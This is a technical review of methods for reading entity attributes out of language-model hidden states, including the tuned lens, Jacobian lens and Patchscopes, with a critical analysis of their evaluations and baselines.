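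The median rank of the model's answer was about 7 for countries' capitals and about 31,000 for their currencies. A country's name alone apparently evokes its capital but not its currency. The attribute lens got 40% of currencies with a prompt that asks for them, so the question evidently makes a difference. The prediction also failed for relations with very few possible answers, such as the gender of a name, where the lens can succeed by elimination.

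### A linear map without derivatives

*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) turns a model into a matrix without using a slope. It runs the model on a prompt and freezes everything that depends on the input, such as the attention weights and the normalisation scale, which leaves a linear map. For the function x², freezing one factor at x = 3 gives the map 3x, which returns the correct value of 9 at that point, whereas the slope there is 6. The map in *TensorLens* takes in every token of the prompt, and the paper averages it over three examples of a relation.

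On Pythia-1B, a small model from 2023, this averaged map matched the model more often than the derivative method on most relations. But the comparison puts the derivative method at a disadvantage, because Atad and colleagues applied it to the input token vectors, where Hernandez and colleagues had already found that it works poorly, and gave it only three examples. They also limited the test to prompts of the same length and to facts whose correct answer was among the model's top 20 predictions. The result suggests that freezing can give a better linear summary of a whole model, but it doesn't show that freezing is better for reading a middle layer.

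### Entities the model has never seen

The attribute lens returns an attribute for any vector it receives, including the state at an invented name. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, suspect that language models have a similar weakness. They asked four chat models 200 questions about made-up entities for each of 15 relations, and counted any definite answer as a hallucination. For example, one model placed the invented star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius.

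To measure how linear each relation is, they fitted a regression map on three quarters of its real examples and tested how well it predicted the answer's hidden state on the rest. The more linear the relation, the more often the models invented an answer instead of declining to answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. On real entities, wrong answers for linear relations were also more likely to be of the right kind, such as naming an actual company as a product's maker.

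Lu and colleagues think a linear relation makes it easy for the model to produce a plausible answer even when it has no fact to retrieve. They did not apply their fitted maps to the invented entities, and they acknowledge that the correlation does not establish the mechanism. Invented names would be as useful a test for the attribute lens as for a trained probe.

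## Lenses fitted without attribute labels

Researchers have to build a new attribute lens for each relation, using prompts that pair, for example, countries with their currencies. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens also place a matrix between the hidden state and the unembedding matrix, but researchers estimate this matrix only once, from ordinary text, and then use it for any entity and relation. Neither estimate uses labels such as "Japan: yen", but both come from the model itself, which already links Japan to the yen.

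### Training on the model's own output

Vocabulary projection treats the contribution of all the remaining layers as zero. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out that this contribution may be far from zero on average, and that the coordinates also drift from layer to layer. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a fitted offset b and a fitted matrix A for each layer:

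p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training starts with A as the identity matrix, which leaves the hidden state unchanged, so at first the lens is the same as the plain projection. Gradient descent then adjusts A and b to reduce

loss = E[KL(p_final ‖ p_ℓ)]

which measures how far the lens's prediction is from the model's own final prediction at the same token. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or some 65 million tokens.

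A trained probe and the tuned lens differ when the model is wrong. If the model's output gave Japan's currency as the won, training on attribute labels would still push a probe towards "yen", but training on the model's output would push the tuned lens towards "won". Belrose and colleagues argue that their loss therefore gives the lens no incentive to learn more than the model has learned. Hewitt and Liang found that probes run this risk.

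This is true of the model as a whole, but not of the hidden state the lens is supposed to read. The state at layer 10 may not yet encode the yen, while the target from the last layer does. A lens can lower its loss by predicting what the layers in between will compute.

### Averaging derivatives over general text

The Jacobian lens has no loss and no target. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines its matrix as

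J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

where t is the token position of the hidden state and t′ is the same position or any later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in a thousand prompts of 128 tokens. The readout is then

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J is the identity matrix, this is again the plain projection. Later positions matter because "yen" rarely comes directly after "Japan" but may well appear a few words later. Unlike the attribute lens, the Jacobian lens has no fitted offset, so it has no built-in bias toward currencies.

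| Lens | What the fit uses | Numbers per layer at width 4,096 | Text used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | Nothing | 0 | None |
| Tuned lens | The model's final predictions | 16,781,312 | About 65 million tokens |
| Jacobian lens | The model's derivatives | 16,777,216 | 128,000 tokens |

*jspace-lenses*, a collection of ready-made Jacobian lenses, includes one for Llama-3.1-8B with a matrix for each of 32 layers, which together contain about 537 million numbers.

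The researcher still has to choose which layer to read. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the Jacobian lens to study uncertainty in language models, fixes the layer in advance at about two-thirds of each model's depth, so the layer can't be chosen by its score on the task.

### What general text can teach a lens

The tuned lens adds the same offset to every hidden state, so the offset can only learn general tendencies, such as which tokens the model produces often. These tendencies have a large effect on the fit. Belrose and colleagues compared each token's average probability under the plain projection with its average under the model. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

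Anthropic's researchers found that in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the projection came from the offset. Without the offset, the two readouts were nearly identical. They conclude that the lens's output doesn't depend on its input at these layers, but only its improvement over the projection is independent of the input. Making common words more likely improves the fit for any text, but it doesn't help "yen" more at "Japan" than at "Mexico".

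The tuned lens's matrix has room for a long list of countries and currencies, but general text gives it little opportunity to learn one, because its target at "Japan" is the next word, which is seldom a currency. In the Jacobian lens, as in the attribute lens, a neuron that responds only to Japan almost disappears from the average, but computations that many entities share can survive. A Jacobian lens could therefore also contain some of what the later layers do.

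The tuned lens shows how a readout can return an answer before the hidden state contains it. On a question about the colour of a planet that the prompt described but did not name, the Jacobian lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red" over successive layers. The tuned lens returned "red" from 38% of the way through the model. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the tuned lens detects what kind of word is coming and returns the most likely word of that kind. "Red" was the correct answer, so a test that scored only correct answers would have counted its early appearance as evidence that the model already knew the answer. A planet with a less common colour would have made a better test.

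### Unspoken steps and swaps

Much of the evidence for the Jacobian lens comes from questions where the model has to identify something that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. After "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens returned "spider" in the middle layers. To test whether the model used "spider" to reach its answer, Anthropic's researchers measured how strongly the hidden state pointed along the lens's directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two values and left the rest of the state unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

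Across 50 such questions, swapping in a randomly chosen alternative produced the matching new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the two animals took effect earlier than swapping the two answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and used it to find the answer. If the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8", the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

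In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and asked for the currency used before the euro where the language is spoken. When they swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the answer changed from the peseta to the franc. With the same swap, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens had returned "Spanish" during both tasks, so a word in the readout can matter for one task and not for another.

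Swaps also failed often. In 192 trials that applied the same swap to several questions about a country, month, animal or number, 76 gave the intended answer. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers, and failures were concentrated where the original word was only weakly present in the lens.

The model can also use information that is missing from the lens readout. When it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the readout. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions. If "yen" is missing at "Japan", the model may not need it yet.

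### The comparison with vocabulary projection

Anthropic's researchers compared the three lenses on six kinds of task with known intermediate steps, and counted a success if the right word ranked highly at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six and the tuned lens did worst. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing in two of the tasks, where the researchers were reading at a full stop or a line break. The next-token prediction at those positions contains little information about the passage.

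The Jacobian lens was only modestly better than the plain projection on questions that combine two facts, which are the closest to entity attributes. But this score counts a hit at any layer, so it misses the lens's main advantage of finding the word at an earlier layer, as it did in Zahedi and colleagues' Dallas prompts. Removing the Jacobian lens's directions also disturbed the model's output about twice as much as removing the projection's.

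Anthropic invited outside commentaries, published together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, notes that variants of the lens limited to the current token were only slightly better than the projection in these tests, so most of the measured gain comes from including later tokens.

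### Why a slope might differ from a fitted map

Nanda also offers an explanation for the tuned lens's poor results. A regression from middle to final states learns the correlations between them, including those that involve things the model computes only later. A derivative describes the effect of a change too small to trigger new computation, so it should stay closer to what the middle state already contains.

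Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give a result that limits this argument. Let f(h) be the average of the final states that follow a hidden state h. If hidden states have a normal distribution, then

E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope that a linear regression would estimate from unlimited data. Under this condition, averaging derivatives gives the same matrix as fitting a regression to the same target.

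The function f(x) = x³ shows why the condition matters. If x has a standard normal distribution, the average slope is E[3x²] = 3, and the regression slope is E[x⁴] / E[x²], which is also 3. If x is always 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the line through the two points has a slope of 1. The slopes differ because the regression uses only the values of f at those two points, while the derivative depends on how f changes near them.

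So the derivative protects against learned associations only to the extent that hidden states are not normally distributed. The tuned lens also differs in predicting only the next token, but this doesn't fully explain its results. A Jacobian lens limited to the current token still did slightly better than the projection, which did better than the tuned lens.

For Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the errors from curvature and from non-normal states were both largest in the early layers, where the lens's readouts are noisy. They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the average. When they kept only the strongest fifth of the pairs, the right intermediate words reached the top ten more often, and the average score over six tasks rose from 18.7 to 22.1. On questions combining two facts, the score barely changed, from 16.6 to 16.4.

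### Replications on open models

Nanda and two junior researchers fitted a Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6 27B using only 25 prompts. This should be enough, because in Anthropic's tests a Jacobian lens fitted on ten prompts outperformed the other two lenses. The team reproduced the results on questions in other languages and on misspelled words, and counted a task about unnamed themes as a success despite low scores. They could not reproduce the results on poetry and arithmetic, possibly because of their errors or because the model was weaker.

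The most relevant result for entity attributes comes from questions that combine two facts. Swapping the intermediate entity changed the answer, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Anthropic's argument that the model identifies the entity first depends on the entity swap working better in earlier layers, which did not happen in Qwen. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related.

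Nanda considered this possibility in more detail. A model might combine a general direction for "French" with one for "capital city" to reach Paris, without first identifying France. For currencies, the lens's "Japan" direction would then partly mean "something Japanese", much like the matrix in the attribute lens. Nanda thinks this is unlikely for Claude because of the difference in depth, but it remains a plausible explanation for Qwen.

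*Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* describes a different kind of test on the same Qwen model. Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim had developed a method that nudges hidden states along a direction to tell whether the model uses that direction as a feature. The Jacobian lens's directions did not behave like features. Because the lens does well in other tests, the two researchers became less confident in both the lens and their own method.

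A self-described beginner obtained the most negative result, using GPT-2 small. On 60 new prompts, the plain projection ranked the model's own next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made no difference. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, the experimenter counted only one of 23 layers as a win for the Jacobian lens, and the ranks there were nearly equal (221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the projection).

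This is weaker evidence against the Jacobian lens than it sounds. Anthropic's researchers had themselves found that it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which they don't consider its purpose. Belrose and colleagues had also noted that the projection works reasonably well on GPT-2 but not on several other models. The Jacobian lens also did worse on the following five tokens, which is harder to explain because its average includes later positions. However, the models were small, and nobody tested unspoken entities or attributes on them.

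Much of both lenses' score came from word frequency. GPT-2's output step gives each token a bonus that does not depend on the hidden state, and this bonus had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Removing it worsened the correct token's typical rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 for the projection, and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens.

Frequency can even reverse a comparison. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the Jacobian matrix's entries, the Jacobian lens won at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top-ranked token was always one of nine generic fillers, such as commas. Similarly, "dollar" could score well as the currency of many countries even if the lens didn't distinguish between them.

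### Early layers and longer names

Barez and colleagues note that the Jacobian lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers could not say whether the earlier layers contain little that the model could put into words or the lens fails to read what is there.

*R-lens* provides evidence that the lens is at least partly responsible. This variant of the Jacobian lens treats some of the model's nonlinear steps as fixed when computing derivatives, similar to the freezing in *TensorLens*, so fewer errors build up on the way back from the output. At "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan, it returned "basketball" at layer 4, compared with layer 20 for the Jacobian lens. At "sushi", it returned "Japan" at layer 2 instead of 14. It had no such advantage on the smallest models.

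Reading out the answer at an earlier layer doesn't necessarily mean that the model had retrieved the fact by then. By construction, the direction for "Japan" is one that later layers tend to turn into the word "Japan". If those layers turn sushi into Japan, the direction may overlap with the model's representation of sushi. *R-lens* also reports that removing its directions lowered accuracy on 30 two-fact questions more than removing the Jacobian lens's directions did, in nearly all models. This shows that the directions matter for the answer, but removing the representation of sushi would also lower accuracy.

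Even a clear readout doesn't show how its words are related. A list containing "Japan", "Mexico", "yen" and "peso" doesn't show which currency belongs to which country. Dehaene and Naccache add that several words in a readout may be aspects of one thing, so "Tokyo" and "yen" at "Japan" may not have been retrieved as separate facts.

Both lenses also return single tokens, so they can't return a multi-token name like "CFA franc" whole. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) extend the Jacobian lens by having the model complete its top tokens into phrases, such as "black" into "black hole". They then score each phrase by how well its internal representation matches the hidden state. The right phrase reached the top ten for 36.6% of prompts, averaged over five models, or 54.5% when they started from the R-lens. The model reads the original prompt while it proposes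 phrases, so it could work out the answer from the prompt, but the separate scoring step ties the result back to the hidden state.

*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares a hidden state with stored states from about three million image captions and returns the closest matches, so it uses neither a fitted matrix nor the vocabulary. In tests on 15 vision-language models, an AI judge rated 68% of the states for the image portions of inputs interpretable this way, compared with 24% using the plain projection. The judge received only the matched words, but the method can also return the whole sentence around each match. If it matched the state at "Japan" with the same word in "Japan's currency is the yen", the stored sentence would supply the answer, "yen".

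## Patching an entity into an inspection prompt

A lens uses a matrix to turn a hidden state into scores, whereas Patchscopes uses the rest of a language model to read the hidden state. For example, a researcher can insert the hidden state for "Japan" into a separate prompt about currencies, and the model continues the prompt in ordinary text.

### Two prompts and one vector

The source prompt can be any text that mentions the entity, such as "The flight to Japan". The inspection prompt asks for the attribute and has a placeholder where the entity would go, such as "The currency of x". Google's PAIR research group uses prompts like this in its explainer of the method to ask for Spain's largest city and official currency.

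The researcher runs the model on the source prompt and saves the hidden state at "Japan" after, say, layer 8, then runs the model on the inspection prompt and, at layer 4 for example, replaces the state at "x" with the saved one. The later layers use the replaced state, and the model generates a continuation. If the continuation is "is the yen", the readout has returned the right currency.

Only one vector passes from the source prompt to the inspection prompt, so the model cannot attend to the source text while it reads the inspection prompt. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that this rules out one kind of leak, because anything the source text contributes to the answer must already be in that vector. If the source sentence mentions prices in yen before it mentions Japan, the vector could still contain a trace of the earlier words.

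### The five settings

The saved state comes from a certain model, prompt, layer and token position. Ghandeharioun and colleagues define what happens to it next by five settings:

- the inspection prompt, T
- the position in that prompt where the state goes, i*
- a mapping, f, which can change the state before it goes in
- the decoder model, M*
- the layer of the decoder at which the state goes in, ℓ* (the insertion layer)

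If h is the saved state and h* is the decoder's own state at position i* and layer ℓ*, the whole intervention is

h* ← f(h)

When the target and the decoder are the same model, f can leave the state unchanged, so there is nothing to fit. When the two models have different widths, f has to map states from one to the other, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues fit this mapping on general text without attribute labels.

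Vocabulary projection is one of several readouts that fit this scheme. It is the special case in which f leaves the state unchanged and the insertion layer is the last one. After that layer, the model only normalises the state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. Attention has finished by then, so the choice of inspection prompt doesn't affect the next-token prediction.

| Readout | Inspection prompt | Mapping | Insertion layer |
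|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | Makes no difference | None | Last |
| Tuned lens | Makes no difference | Fitted matrix and offset | Last |
| Attribute lens | Same as the source prompt | Linear map for one relation | Last |
| Patchscopes for attributes | "The currency of x" | None | Every layer in turn |

The insertion layer determines how much of the model can still process the state before the answer appears. Nearly the whole model can do so if the state is inserted at the first layer, but if it is inserted at the last, the readout uses only what is already in the state.

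The wording of the prompt also matters. Li and colleagues read one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and replaced prompts such as "The official currency of x" with close paraphrases such as "The monetary unit of x". Accuracy fell by an average of 0.014, a small drop in absolute terms, but most scores in that setting were only around 0.1.

### Twelve relations on GPT-J

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested attribute extraction on relations from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues, with GPT-J as both target and decoder. They first typed each entity's name into the inspection prompt and kept the entity only if the correct attribute appeared in the model's next 20 tokens. For the entities that passed, they sampled five passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and cut each to at most 20 tokens around the name. They took the hidden state from the last token of the name. Twelve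 relations had enough examples for the main comparison, which gave 1,453 data points.

The competing readout was a set of logistic probes on the same hidden states, one per layer. The probes were evaluated with three-fold cross-validation, which trains on two thirds of the data, tests on the other third, and repeats until each third has served as the test set. The scores below are averages over the source layers.

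| Relation | Probe (%) | Patchscopes (%) | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food's country of origin | 5.1 | 63.8 | Patchscopes |
| Company CEO | 5.0 | 47.8 | Patchscopes |
| Task done by a tool | 10.1 | 48.1 | Patchscopes |
| Fruit's outside colour | 35.5 | 71.0 | Patchscopes |
| Country currency | 17.7 | 51.0 | Patchscopes |
| Substance's phase | 73.8 | 91.9 | Patchscopes |
| Product's company | 58.9 | 63.2 | Neither |
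| Star's constellation | 17.5 | 18.4 | Neither |
| Fruit's inside colour | 37.4 | 38.0 | Neither |
| Athlete's position | 75.9 | 72.2 | Neither |
| Athlete's sport | 53.8 | 46.3 | Neither |
| Object's category | 65.6 | 54.8 | Probe |

Patchscopes did consistently better on states from early layers and as well or better on states from middle layers. Nearly all the cases where it did worse involved late layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that late states mostly represent the next token, which makes the attribute harder for the model to extract. Hernandez and colleagues had offered the same explanation for why their attribute lens did worse in late layers.

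The significance tests compare the two methods layer by layer, treating each layer as one observation. But neighbouring layers hold similar states, and the same entities appear at every layer. A small p-value therefore shows that the advantage persists through GPT-J's layers, but is little evidence that it would persist with a different set of countries.

### What the probe had to work with

Six of the twelve relations have fewer than 40 data points, which leaves at most 26 for training in each round. The probe has 4,096 weights for every possible answer. As with Japan and the yen, the probe can't return the name of a CEO who appears only once in the data, because that name is missing from the training set whenever the company is in the test set.

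The effect is clearest in seven other relations, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues report separately because the probe failed completely on them. For country to capital, the probe scored 0% and Patchscopes 61.6%. Every country has its own capital, so the capitals of new countries are missing from the probe's training labels, and it would score zero even if the hidden states contained the answer. Leaving these relations out of the main comparison was fair to the probe, but the same problem affects the currency and CEO results to a lesser degree.

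The sizes of the relations are roughly what one would expect if the probe did worse because it had too few labeled examples, not because the hidden states lacked the information. In the original dataset, before any filtering, five of the six relations on which Patchscopes outperformed the probe have between 30 and 52 examples. The sixth, company CEO, has 298, but most companies have different CEOs, so most labels have only one example. On the four relations with more than 300 examples, neither method was significantly better.

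A probe like the one Ravfogel and colleagues later trained, which can return words that were not in its training data, would have been a stronger baseline. Someone who has thirty labelled countries and wants their currencies may not care why the ordinary probe fails, and for them a method that needs no labels is better. The comparison is misleading only when someone uses it to argue about what the hidden states contain.

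### Many tries for each entity

Patchscopes was also scored more leniently than the probe, which made a single guess for each hidden state. Patchscopes generated up to 28 texts per hidden state, one for each insertion layer, and was counted correct if any of them contained the attribute in its first 20 tokens.

If a blind guess is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent guesses is right is

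1 − (1 − p)^k

A readout with no information about the entity that is right 5% of the time at each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers (p = 0.05, k = 32) would score 1 − 0.95³² = 81%.

| Chance of a lucky guess | 1 try | 4 tries | 28 tries | 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 25% | 28% |
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 76% | 81% |
| 20% | 20% | 59% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Real tries are not independent, so they raise the chance by less than this. Inserting the state at layer 5 and then at layer 6 will often produce much the same text. If the 28 insertion layers gave only four different texts, a 5% chance per text would grow to 19% rather than 76%. However, a single 20-token text can mention several currencies, so it can contain more than one guess.

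Li and colleagues measured how high a score the rule gives without any hidden states. They used invented people with shuffled attributes, so that a name gave no clue to, say, the person's favourite sport. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about each person 32 times with different random seeds and counted the answer as correct if any attempt was right.

| Attribute | One prompt, no hidden state | 32 prompts, no hidden state | Patchscopes, 32 insertion layers |
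|---|---|---|---|
| Board game | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Sport | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Music genre | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Country | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Drink | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Food | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The prompted model could not have known these attributes, so its hits were luck. For sports, 32 independent tries at 3% each would have given about 62%, but the actual score was 19%, so the tries overlapped considerably. Even so, the rule turned a score near zero into one that could be mistaken for modest success. Patchscopes did slightly better on most attributes. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the chat model's wordiness, since it often failed to reach an answer within 20 tokens. That seems plausible, but they did not test it separately.

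They also ran Patchscopes on real entities. For currencies, it scored 0.31 when they averaged over 15 source layers and counted a hit at any insertion layer. It scored 0.11 when they used only layer 15 as the source and the first layer for insertion. Some of this drop must come from inserting a state from the middle of the model into a layer that normally processes raw tokens, so the drop overstates the scoring rule's effect. The scores are also unstable. When they ran the same experiment one job after another instead of in parallel, the 0.31 became 0.40.

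How much the rule helps depends on the relation. A substance is solid, liquid or gas, so four independent random guesses would include the right phase about 80% of the time, which makes Patchscopes' 91.9% on GPT-J not very impressive. But 28 random guesses per company would not find the right CEO for nearly half the companies in a list, so luck alone cannot explain the CEO score. A fairer rule would choose the insertion layer using some of the entities and score the others at that layer alone, which would probably lower the CEO score.

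### Identifying Japan or storing the yen

The CEO result is still hard to interpret. No linear readout that Hernandez and colleagues tried got above 6% on this relation. The hidden state at a company's name may store the CEO in a nonlinear form that only the model's own layers can decode, or it may only identify the company, in which case the layers after the insertion retrieve the CEO.

The model could easily look up the attribute itself, because Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept an entity only if GPT-J gave the right attribute when the entity's name stood in the inspection prompt. Using the name would therefore score 100% on these entities. A hidden state that identifies the entity as its name does can score well without containing the attribute, such as a currency or CEO.

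In the extreme case, a researcher would replace "x" in "The currency of x" with the embedding of the token "Japan", inserted ahead of the first layer. In GPT-J, this is the same as typing "The currency of Japan", so the model would answer "yen" even though no layer had processed the embedding before it was inserted. The experiment begins one layer later, with states that have changed only a little from the embedding. This is probably a large part of why Patchscopes beat the probe in the early layers.

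Two hypothetical models illustrate the ambiguity. Model A stores "yen" in the state at "Japan" by layer 5, while model B stores only the country there and looks up the currency at layer 15. If a researcher saves the state after layer 5 and inserts it at layer 5 of the inspection prompt, both models return "yen", and the any-layer rule scores both as correct. But only model A's saved state contained the currency, since model B looked it up at layer 15 while processing the inspection prompt.

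Inserting the state after layer 15 should distinguish the two models, because model B would have no lookup left to run. Ghandeharioun and colleagues broke down their results by source and insertion layer. Success was highest when both were in the early to middle layers and lower for late insertion, as expected under model B.

Late insertion has another problem. After "The currency of x", the model usually has to generate "is the" before it names the currency. At that point it attends back to the placeholder's position. In the layers after the insertion, attention retrieves the state for Japan, but in all the earlier layers it still retrieves the state for "x", so later insertion leaves the placeholder in more layers.

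Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination, and another of their experiments shows an example. They asked Vicuna-13B, a 2023 chat model, to describe the entity behind the inserted state, using the same layer for source and insertion. For "Paris Hilton", the descriptions went from rigatoni to Hilton Hotels to the socialite over the first six layers. From layer 7 on, the model described a placeholder for a variable. A failure at a later layer may therefore mean that the state lacked the attribute or that the placeholder interfered.

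Barez and colleagues warn more generally that an inserted state can put the decoder in conditions that did not occur in training, which may distort or erase information in the state. So an answer, whether right or wrong, is only weak evidence about whether the attribute is stored.

### The caveat in the original paper

None of this contradicts the more careful claims Ghandeharioun and colleagues make. In describing the framework, they claim only that information "can be decoded from the patched representation via the post-patching computation". They add in their appendix that success in early layers means the state holds enough information for the model's own computation to extract the attribute without the original context, not that the attribute is explicitly encoded.

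However, "enough information" is a weak condition. Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that any state that identifies Japan carries full information about Japan's currency, as does the printed word "Japan". Barez and colleagues similarly argue that a nonlinear probe that works out the property itself shows at most that the property is "computable from" the hidden state, not that it is "encoded in" it. An inspection prompt is a far more powerful readout than any commonly used probe, because billions of trained weights that already contain the facts in question may process the state after it is inserted.

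This makes it odd to compare Patchscopes with a linear probe, because the two readouts test different things. A linear probe that returns the right currency for held-out countries shows that the currencies, or something that goes with them such as the region, lie along directions in the hidden state. An inspection prompt that returns the right currency shows that the hidden state can stand in for the country's name. A hidden state could easily do this even if a linear probe could not read the currency from it.

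### The case for expressive readouts

Ghandeharioun and colleagues argue that a powerful decoder is an advantage because it can capture relations that no linear map can and doesn't need a list of possible answers. Probes and vocabulary projections also do poorly in early layers, where the model is still resolving what a name refers to.

Their best evidence on this last point comes from Vicuna-13B reading "Diana, Princess of Wales". They took the state at the end of the name from successive layers and had the model describe each one. For layers 1 and 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. For layer 4, it described a title for queens and other royal women, and for layer 5, the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. It didn't describe Diana herself until layer 6. A probe could detect these earlier readings only if somebody had listed "Wales" and "the wife of the Prince of Wales"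 as possible answers in advance, which hardly anyone would think to do.

The question here is which entity the state identifies, so it doesn't matter whether the state also stores that entity's attributes. The description at layer 6 mentions Diana's beauty and humanitarian work, which may well come from the decoder, but those details aren't needed to see that the model has put the name together by then.

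The decoder also helped with a simpler task, predicting the model's own next token from a middle layer. The inspection prompt repeats a few arbitrary tokens, as in "cat → cat; hello → hello", and ends with the placeholder, so that the model repeats whatever the state stands for. From layer 10 upwards, patching predicted the model's output better than the plain projection did in all four models tested. It also predicted better than a matrix and offset fitted by regression on 10,000 text samples. In the first ten layers, patching was no better than the projection.

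A third experiment uses the decoder's knowledge on purpose. Vicuna-13B could name the company behind Visual Basic and could name Microsoft's CEO, yet often failed when a question combined the two steps. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the state at the end of "the company that created Visual Basic Script" and inserted it at the end of "The current CEO of". On 46 such questions, the model answered 50% correctly with the inserted state, 20% when asked the plain question, and 36% when asked to think step by step.

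For this to work, the state only has to identify Microsoft, and the model can supply Satya Nadella. But the scoring was more lenient than in the attribute experiment, because an answer counted if any combination of source layer and insertion layer produced it. A model with 40 layers allows 1,600 combinations, while the two baselines had one attempt each. The researchers also had to know where to split the question. They present the result as a proof of concept, not as a competitor to step-by-step prompting.

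Ghandeharioun and colleagues take their argument for expressive readouts furthest when they decode with a larger model. When Vicuna-13B decoded states from Vicuna-7B, its descriptions were generally closer to Wikipedia's than Vicuna-7B's own. The researchers interpret this as a better view of the smaller model, but it could equally be that the larger model knows more about the entities. A state that identifies Diana would be enough for the larger model to write a more accurate description, including facts the smaller model never learned.

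## Testing whose knowledge the inspection prompt returns

When one model describes another's hidden state, a correct fact could have come from either model. A fair test needs facts that only one of them has learned. Li and colleagues created such facts by inventing people and training only one model on their biographies. They had first checked whether the usual attribute tests require a hidden state.

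### Answering without a hidden state

Li and colleagues call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not through black-box access, such as prompting. A secret word that a model has learned to conceal would be privileged. Japan's currency is not, because anyone can ask the model for it, so even a readout that correctly decodes "yen" from the state at "Japan" conveys nothing privileged.

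Their no-activation baseline gives the decoder the source text and the question as ordinary text, with no hidden state. For example, the decoder receives the words "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", followed by the question about the currency. They ran this baseline on six of the relations that Ghandeharioun and colleagues had used, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both target and decoder.

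Besides Patchscopes, they tested a trained decoder from *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026). The decoder is a copy of the target model, fine-tuned on 16,732 examples to answer questions about the target's hidden states. Those questions concern goals, personas and information in the target's prompt, and none asks for the attributes tested here. Despite this fine-tuning, the decoder counts as training-free under the broad definition, which excludes only fitting on attribute labels. It receives the states at all tokens of the source text, whereas Patchscopes receives the state at only one.

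In a second control, Li and colleagues trained models on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its hidden states at layer 15. Llama then answered the question from the reconstructed text alone.

| Relation | Original text | Patchscopes | Trained decoder | Text rebuilt from one state | Text rebuilt from all states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country currency | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
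| Food's country of origin | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

The original text did as well as the trained decoder and much better than Patchscopes, even though Patchscopes had 32 attempts at each answer. Running the Patchscopes jobs in a different order raised its average to 0.49, still well below 0.64. With another model, Ministral-8B-Instruct, the averages were 0.68 for text, 0.61 for the trained decoder and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

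The trained decoder did beat the text baseline significantly on athletes' positions and sports. This may be another effect of the 20-token limit, because the trained decoder, unlike the chat model, has learned to answer briefly.

The trained decoder must have used the hidden state, because its question doesn't name the country. But the baseline shows that a model with Llama's knowledge can score 0.82 on currencies from the country alone, so a high score on this test can't show that the state contained the currency.

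Pan and colleagues had drawn a stronger conclusion. They acknowledge that their decoder might hallucinate, but argue that it could not perform so well on reading tasks if it did. Its performance rules out random invention, but the decoder could still recognise New Zealand and recall the dollar from its own weights, since such recollections are usually correct. Their reported lead of 32 points over linear probes is also hard to interpret, because they compared a decoder for Llama 3 with probe scores that Ghandeharioun and colleagues had measured on GPT-J.

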